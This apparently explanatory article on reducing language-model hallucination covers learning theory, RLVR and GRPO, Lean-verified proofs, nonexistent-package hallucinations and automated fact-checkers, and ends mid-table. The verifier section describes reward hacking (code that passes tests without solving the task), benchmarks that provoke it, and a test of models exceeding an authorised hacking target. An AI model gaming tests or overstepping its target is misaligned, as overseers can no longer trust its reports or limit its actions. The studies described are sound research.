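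The losses in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a sixth and a third of the correct answers, are consistent with this. But discrimination depends on training. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, it was 0.50 after right-or-wrong training and 0.69 with the calibrated reward. Other researchers think models store more information about what is true than current methods can extract. If so, discrimination could rise further. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for the whole range of obscure facts.

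They recommend that models express doubt instead of withholding so many answers. A model that is 60% sure would give its answer and add that it might be mistaken. Users would still get the correct answers, and the errors would no longer count as hallucinations because the model wouldn't present them as fact. This is a sensible compromise when the user can check the answer. It works less well for people who ignore warnings, and Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold the answer from them.

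Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its "intrinsic uncertainty", which shows in how often the model would contradict itself if asked again. A program can measure this by sampling more answers, without knowing which one is true. The consistency check on SimpleQA also worked without an answer key. But if a model gives the same wrong date every time, the date counts as reliable under both methods. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and see more knowledge as the only remedy.

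### Rewards need a judge

A developer needs information from outside the model to penalise a consistent error in training. For factual questions, Damani and colleagues compared the model's answers with reference answers, letter by letter. Shi and colleagues had another language model, o3-mini, rewrite solvable problems as unanswerable ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of the rewritten problems in it were faulty. If a faulty problem can still be solved, the reward trains the model to refuse it.

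Wei and colleagues show that how answers are graded can strongly affect whether a model abstains. Their main experiments used a language model as the grader. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, Llama abstained on nearly every question. Only 3.6% of its responses were wrong, but the published scores imply that almost none were right. Such a check probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording. Answering then loses points on average, and Che and colleagues expect a model to abstain when that happens.

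## Why does correcting errors require examples of errors?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that a program generally cannot learn to spot falsehoods by reading only true statements, even with unlimited computing power and an endless supply of them. It becomes possible if the program also sees false statements labelled as false. Their proof builds on a theory from the 1960s about learning rules from examples. Learning from true statements alone would have been convenient, because true text is plentiful and labelling answers as true or false is expensive.

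### Learning a rule from examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a game between a teacher and a learner. Both know a list of candidate languages, which can be any sets of strings, numbers or statements. The teacher secretly picks one and shows its members one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every member. After each example, the learner guesses the language. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it, even if it can't tell when this has happened. Gold called this identification in the limit.

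Suppose the candidate rules are "even numbers" and "all whole numbers", and the teacher has shown 2, 8, 14 and 100. These examples fit both rules, and so would a million more even numbers. If the teacher then shows 7 labelled "not in the set", the rule must be "even numbers".

With only two candidates, the learner doesn't need the label. It can guess "even numbers" until an odd number appears. The learner will always end up with the right guess, but if that guess is "even numbers", it can never be certain.

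The strategy fails when the list is infinite. For example, the list could also include, for each odd number n, the set of all even numbers and the odd numbers up to n. The teacher shows the even numbers and 1 until the learner guesses that set, then adds 3 and waits for the learner to guess the new set, then adds 5, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these sets, it has failed on that set. Otherwise, it keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on the set of all whole numbers, which is what the teacher is showing.

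Labels solve this problem too. The learner guesses "all whole numbers" until the teacher labels a number as wrong. If that number is 7, only four candidates remain: the even numbers alone, with 1, with 1 and 3, or with 1, 3 and 5.

In 1980 Dana Angluin determined when a learner can identify the right candidate on a list without labels. Every candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that is not wholly included in any smaller candidate within it. In the two-rule case, 7 is a tell-tale for "all whole numbers". On the infinite list, "all whole numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite selection of numbers also fits a smaller candidate. If the teacher labels every item as in or out, a learner can identify the right candidate on any countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

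### From numbers to false statements

Karbasi and colleagues replace the numbers with statements. Each candidate language is the set of all statements true in one possible world. A detector reads true statements about the actual world and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. It must decide whether the model ever produces a false statement. They prove that a detector can do this from true statements alone exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same statements.

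One direction of the proof is simple. Once a learner has identified the world, the detector can search all possible statements for one that the model produces but that is false in that world.

The other direction uses a detector to build a learner. True statements gradually eliminate every candidate world in which one of them is false, but they can't eliminate worlds that are too permissive, in which some false statements hold along with all the true ones. To find those, the learner gives each candidate world to the detector as if it were a language model's output, and the detector flags the permissive ones. The first world on the list that fits the true statements and isn't flagged is the right one. Building a detector is therefore as hard as Gold's problem, which is unsolvable for most infinite lists.

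A detector can't distinguish a falsehood from a truth it hasn't yet been shown. A larger detector has the same problem, so scaling doesn't help within this model.

With labelled statements, detection works for every countable list. For each statement labelled "false", the detector checks whether the model produces it. If the model hallucinates, this check will eventually catch it, but only because every possible statement eventually gets a label. This detector never has to generalise, whereas a practical one must recognise falsehoods that nobody has labelled.

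The impossibility result also matters more for publications than for birthdays. A person has only one birthday, so every candidate world allows exactly one date, and a true date rules out the other 364. But reading ten real titles by a scientist doesn't show that an eleventh is invented. True text therefore provides more information about wrong dates than about invented references.

Karbasi and colleagues list other simplifications: every statement is clearly true or false, the labels contain no mistakes, and the model generates text without a prompt. They also count a model as hallucinating if it can produce even one false statement, and they leave open whether it would be easier to detect only models that hallucinate often.

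### Avoiding errors without labels

A model can avoid stating falsehoods without being able to recognise every one. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a generator that sees only true examples can eventually produce only new, correct ones. In the two-rule case, it can keep naming new even numbers, which are correct under either rule.

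*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) also limits the total number of mistakes. With a finite list of N candidates, its generator makes at most log₂ N mistakes, so a million candidates allow no more than 19. Nobody tells the generator when it is wrong. It chooses each statement by a weighted vote among the candidates that fit all the examples so far, then doubles the weight of any candidate under which that statement would be false.

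These results show that labelled errors are not always necessary, but the generator may have to leave out much of what is true. For example, if all whole numbers are correct, a generator that names only even numbers makes no errors but never names 7. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that true examples alone are generally not enough for a generator to avoid falsehoods and still cover the full range of true statements, but adding labelled false examples makes this possible for every countable list. The generator in these proofs also chooses its own subject, whereas a chatbot that has to give a particular person's birthday can't substitute a safer fact, though it can abstain.

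### How many labels, and how reliable?

Karbasi and colleagues don't say how many labels a detector needs or what happens if some are wrong, but research on related problems gives partial answers. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) studied a learner that can query whether an example is invalid. The number of queries it needs often grows exponentially if the final model must belong to a fixed class, but only polynomially if the model may lie outside that class.

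*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) calculates how many examples a generator needs when the list of candidate languages is finite. For ten candidates from a simple class called partially ordered languages, with a two-letter alphabet and rules of at most five states each, the upper bound is 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion examples. Each truthful answer to "does this string belong?" divides the bound by 16, so five answers reduce it to about 2 million. A hundred wrong examples add only 1,000 to the bound.

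Wrong examples are a bigger problem for infinite lists. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that for some of them a single wrong example makes correct generation impossible. An unlimited number of truthful answers makes correct generation possible for some additional lists, but a limited number doesn't.

Labels can also be incomplete. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair is correct, but not which one. For some lists of candidates, the learner can still succeed despite any finite number of faulty pairs. If the number of faulty pairs grows without limit, however slowly, no learner can reliably tell even two candidates apart. This impossibility result assumes that an adversary places the faults where they do the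 most damage. Random mistakes are less harmful, because repeated labels can average them out.

Practical detectors can generalise from a sample of labelled examples. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a text classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score was 0.01 after training on 2,100 labelled examples, 0.70 after 5,300 and 0.95 after 21,000. Training a small language model against this detector cut the model's hallucination rate from 85.5% to 37.7%. In *PARALLAX* (2026), two classifiers that read a model's internal activity came close to their best performance with only 250 labels, though a third needed at least 500 to beat chance reliably.

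*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that training on wrong labels makes detectors worse. Detectors based on language models also appear better than they are when a language model labels the test data.

### Why imitation can teach a model to guess

In a 2023 lecture, John Schulman connected this theory to the first step of post-training, in which the model imitates answers written by people. His example, as reported by The Decoder, asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the written answer is "Solo". Imitating this answer trains the model to recall the title if it stored it in pretraining, and to guess a title if it didn't. The person writing the answer can't prevent the model from learning to guess without knowing what it has stored.

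Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains why scoring the model's own answers should help. Some invented answers will be right by luck, but most will score badly, so in the long run the model should learn to rely on its stored knowledge or, if the reward favours abstaining over a wrong answer, to abstain. Goldberg also argues from learning theory that a teacher who only gives demonstrations can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, and that a learner who can ask whether a guess is right can't be misled this way.

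*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) supports Schulman's claim about imitation. The researchers varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

The main objection is that the fault lies in training examples that don't match what the model knows, and that developers can fix this without rewards. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a model answers unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar questions were answered in its training examples. If those answers were "I don't know", the model should learn to give that answer too. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) matches the training answers to what the model can consistently recall. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages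 Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes self-distillation, in which an earlier snapshot of the model serves as its teacher during training.

This objection weakens the case for reinforcement learning in particular, but it does less to show that a model can do without feedback on its own answers. A model can be consistently wrong, so a developer has to compare its answers with correct ones to find out what it knows. Self-distillation can limit the damage from new training, but an earlier snapshot of the model can't correct errors it already makes.

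Reinforcement learning can also fail to reduce hallucination. A reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out in a comment that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models trained only by imitation hallucinated less than models also trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The rewards came from human preferences, and Schulman himself warned that such rewards reflect "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that the people giving them often lack the information to check a claim.

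### Where labels can come from

Automatic checks can be accurate for one kind of error and poor for another. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations in a small sample of financial texts, but 46.6% of errors about the size of a figure. Human annotators agreed only moderately about claims that a text merely implied. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used a language model to label errors. People agreed with 84% of a sample of its labels, and the model found 81% of 904 errors that the researchers had planted.

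The table gives a rough comparison of the main sources.

| Source | Cost per label | Delay | Coverage | How closely it tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program or proof checker | Very low once the check exists | Usually seconds or minutes | Code, formal proofs, exact answers | Very closely, within what the check covers |
| Reference document | Low | Seconds | Only what the document contains | Closely, if it is correct and up to date |
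| Expert | High | Minutes to days | Most subjects, but few answers | Usually closely, though experts can disagree |
| Another model | Low to moderate | Seconds or minutes | Almost any answer | Unevenly, and it may share the first model's errors |
| User | Almost nothing | Seconds to days | Whatever people ask about | Loosely, unless the user can check the answer |
| Later event | Low to record, high to link to an answer | Days to years | Predictions, and advice with a visible result | Closely for predictions, less so for advice, where luck also affects the result |

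## Why does scaling work better in code and mathematics?

The case for scaling is strongest in code and mathematics because developers can use computing power to generate answers and label them with test suites and proof checkers. In most other subjects, developers have to get information about errors from another source, however much computing power they have.

The method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a verifier checks each sampled answer and its verdict is the reward. It became prominent in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, but they credit it as the main reason for the advances of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained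 model, without first training it to imitate written answers.

### One problem, eight answers

A round of RLVR has four steps:

1. The model answers the same problem several times. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics it usually compares the final result with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
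3. A program compares each reward with the average of the group.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO, the training method used in the experiments on abstention, converts each reward into an "advantage":

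advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. A cap limits how far one update can change any token's probability.

The advantages depend on how hard the problem is for the model:

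| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on the model. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

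More computing power can help with problems a model can barely solve. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts produce a correct answer less than 1% of the time, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one 63% of the time. The developer then has a correct solution that no person had to write.

The wrong answers are also useful, because they are labelled examples of the model's current mistakes. If training removes one kind of mistake and the model starts making another, the verifier labels the new kind as well. Eight answers to each of 1,000 problems give 8,000 labels. The students who checked HalluHard's citations needed about five minutes per claim, so 8,000 labels would take them about 670 hours.

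People still have to write the problems and the answer key or tests in advance, but only once per problem. The verifier can then grade any number of answers. A proof checker doesn't even need an answer key.

### Why checking is often easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a series of trial divisions. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. Wei's "verifier's law" lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

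- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The verdict ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Competition mathematics and programming tasks with good tests meet the first four conditions. They usually fail the fifth, but a developer can get a graded score by averaging many pass-or-fail verdicts. In other fields, checking an answer can be harder than proposing one. Wei's examples are an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet that takes a sentence to describe but years to test.

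Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that how much an AI can "practice" a task depends partly on whether it can start again from the same point (quoted in Willison, 2025). A program can rerun code many times, but no one can return a patient to the same state of health to try different advice.

A verifier is also useful after training. If a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, 500 attempts will include at least one valid proof 99% of the time, and a proof checker can pick it out. A majority vote would rarely select an answer that appears in only 1% of attempts. Five hundred random guesses at a stranger's birthday would include the right date about 75% of the time, but no program could identify it without a record of birthdays.

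Wei's law is a conjecture with less evidence than the word "law" suggests. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that benchmarks without a good verifier rarely become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

### Results in 2026

The past year's results are what we would expect from the law. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this number to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

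Easy verification doesn't guarantee quick success, however. Astra scores 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and 42% on ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

The most impressive results come from formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that a person or, in practice, a computer has checked exhaustively against the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians write these proofs in special languages such as Lean. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

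LeCun's argument about accumulating errors implies that such a text would be nearly impossible. With an average of one independent error per million lines, 13 million unchecked lines would be error-free only about twice in a million attempts. But Lean checks every step, and the model can redo the ones that fail, so errors take computing time but don't remain in the finished proof. Kleppmann (2025) writes of proof-writing models in *Prediction* that "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

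On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude". According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written. No referee could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

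Verification has also spread to ordinary software. Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't show that an untried input is safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Claude started from existing fuzz tests and proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

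With a verifier, more computing also produces more feedback, so the effects of scale and feedback on these results are hard to separate, even in principle.

### What a verifier can miss

A wrong argument can lead to a right answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A verifier that checks only the final answer would reward this method, and training would make the model more likely to use it. Crossing out both threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

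Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems to check whether it was valid. Of 25 primary-school problems that a pretrained model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. After RLVR, the number was 23 out of 25. On six harder competition problems, it was five for a pretrained model and four for one with RLVR. Most of the solved problems therefore had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, but these counts don't show what share of all correct answers came from bad reasoning.

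Comparing final answers also doesn't work for proofs, because the conclusion is already in the question. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one language model to grade whole proofs and used its grades as rewards for the model that wrote the proofs. This method can grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, but the grader can make mistakes. A formal language such as Lean avoids grading mistakes by making every step explicit enough for a simple program to check.

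Tests of code have a similar weakness. Suppose a function should report whether a number is prime, and the tests try 7, 9, 11 and 15. A program that answers "yes" for 7 and 11 and "no" for everything else passes all four tests, but it is wrong about 13. A model rewarded for writing this program would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, so passing one person's tests shows only that the code does what that person thought to check.

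Researchers can provoke such behaviour. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, gives models a specification and tests that contradict it, so a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. In a related test, OpenAI measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, both without the released product's safeguards.

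Formal proofs rule out most of these tricks, but a proof guarantees only the statement that someone wrote down. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. A short piece of Lean code seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

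Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

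Checking the statement can be a large task. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

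The software proofs have similar limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified entry points and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't show that the libraries compute the right results, and a real machine could differ from the model.

A checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models helped expose several in Lean and other proof checkers in 2026. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof, but Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked to. In response, he built a checker with its own formal proof of correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

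### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues study this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, while a large k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

An invented example with two problems shows how these can move in opposite directions.

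| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training makes the model ten times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, those trained with RLVR did better when given one attempt at a problem, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RLVR-trained version. The pretrained models could already produce the solutions that the RLVR-trained models found. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve.

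*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces this to the way RLVR learns. If none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, training has no success to reinforce, as in the first row of the earlier table. RLVR therefore doesn't help the model with the problems that would require new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can overcome this. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites evidence that even ordinary RLVR occasionally produces correct solutions that the original model could not. It proposes a two-stage account of training in which the model's abilities can either shrink or grow.

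The findings of Yue and colleagues probably hold for the models they tested, but these were small by today's standards. The main mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and trained on school and competition problems. Yue and colleagues attribute their findings to current methods and suggest scaling up training and letting models interact with an environment over many steps. A pretrained model seems unlikely to produce the Riemann proof through repeated sampling alone. But the systems behind recent proofs also search and revise using a checker, so their success doesn't show what RLVR did to the underlying model.

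This dispute matters less for hallucinations than it might seem, because a chatbot's user usually sees one answer. In the invented example, the chance that this answer is wrong falls from 97% to 70% without any new ability, so greater reliability is valuable in itself. However, rewarding models only for correct answers also made them refuse fewer unanswerable questions.

### Packages that do not exist

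In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested what models do when a user asks for code that can't exist. They wrote 270 such requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests contradicted a theorem, for example by asking for an exact count of the distinct items in a data stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package or feature that nobody had published. Packages are ready-made code that programmers install from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust.

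In this study, a model hallucinates if it writes code that relies on something that doesn't exist or can't work, even if it adds a warning. The table shows how often this happened.

| Parameters | Theoretically impossible requests | Nonexistent packages and features | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
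| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but only slightly better at recognising invented packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, treated the package as real in all 22 requests that named a nonexistent npm package or Rust crate. When a user asked for help with the nonexistent package "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

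Size may not explain all of the improvement on impossible requests. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same training recipe. The model with 120 billion parameters hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical requests, and the one with 20 billion on 30%. On nonexistent packages and features, their rates were 80% and 79%.

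Whether a package exists is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. A model can work out that a request is impossible from a theorem that many textbooks explain, but it can't work out whether someone once published a package called "serde_ultra". The name follows the same pattern as many real ones and, as with invented publications, the training text hardly ever records which plausible names are unused. The models did detect visible flaws, handling misspelled names of real packages correctly 86% of the time, but they went along with correctly spelled, invented npm packages 94% of the time.

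MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better than the other models, inventing details for only half of the nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates. But on 28 of 361 requests, it reached its output limit without giving an answer. Long reasoning did not reliably prevent hallucinations either. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters hallucinated on 68% of all the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a non-reasoning model of the same size.

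Dasu and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, and the models they did test answered without tools. An assistant that ran its own installation command would often get an error message. Looking up the package name in the registry would catch the mistake even earlier and takes almost no effort. Dasu and colleagues recommend this check for models of every size.

A registry lookup can catch an invented package name only before an attacker registers it. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and fills the package with malicious code, so a later lookup finds a real package. A name can also belong to an unrelated package. One model recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but the real pywfm is a machine learning tool. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the code used only real components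 and the false claim was in a comment, a name or the explanation, where a registry lookup would not find it.

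## Can factual claims in open-ended answers be checked automatically?

A program can look up a package name in a registry, but no registry lists every true statement about history, medicine or law. Researchers have therefore built checkers that treat a long answer as a collection of small claims. Most of them work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
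2. A search program looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web.
3. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into one score, which can serve as a reward in training.

With such a score, developers can apply reinforcement learning to biographies and explanations as well as to code. How well this works depends on how often the verdicts are right and what the formula rewards.

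### How accurate are the checkers?

The approach goes back to *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for biographies of 183 people and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. They scored claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

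Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic checker. Its estimates of a model's overall score had an error rate below 2%. An overall score can be accurate even if many verdicts are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Training is more demanding because it needs correct verdicts on individual answers.

Later checkers covered more subjects. SAFE, which *HalluLens* describes, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore skips opinions and other unverifiable statements.

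Splitting an answer into claims generally works well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one misstatement of the answer and three omissions. But *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that splitting too finely can remove qualifications and sources. For example, "The company says its battery lasts ten years" might become "The battery lasts ten years".

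Judging the claims is much less reliable. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on a set of human-labelled answers. The table shows how often each checker accepted claims that people had labelled unsupported.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% |
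| VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore | 16 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% |

EAVer needs few searches because it groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. But even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) partly explains why with an error analysis, in which checkers sometimes relied on outdated pages or approved a claim with several parts after finding evidence for only one.

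A checker that makes many mistakes can still provide a useful training reward. If it misses half of all false claims at random, an answer with one false claim passes half of the time and an answer with three false claims passes one time in eight, so training still favours answers with fewer false claims. Systematic mistakes do more damage, because the model can learn to make the kinds of false claims that the checker accepts.

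### A reward only for answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) skipped the splitting step and scored each answer as a whole. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on questions real users had asked chatbots. For each question, they saved up to ten web pages in advance. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each question. A program selected the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the answer with them. The reward was 0 if Qwen3-32B found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

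For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with a graded reward based on VeriScore, which rises with the share of supported claims. The table shows the results for the larger model. PopQA contains short questions about well-known and obscure people and things, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the quality of a model's answers with that of a reference model's answers.

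| Measure | Before training | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers on PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers on GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced the share of wrong claims in long answers by 39.3%. The paper's summary also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but those are percentage-point drops. Relative to the starting rates, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.

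On the short questions, the improvement came from abstaining. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the PopQA questions, and its share of correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess, its accuracy was practically the same as before, so training hadn't changed how much it knew. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so the number of wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5.

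The answer "I don't know" doesn't contradict any web page, so it also earns a reward of 1. Unlike the three-way reward in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, this reward doesn't favour a correct answer over an abstention. The model keeps giving correct answers mainly because a separate term penalises it for moving too far from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

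### Why the graded reward did worse

A hypothetical example shows one benefit of all-or-nothing grading. A model writes four answers of ten claims each, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 false claims. The table shows the advantage each answer would get under GRPO, the training method used here.

| False claims | Graded reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.73 |
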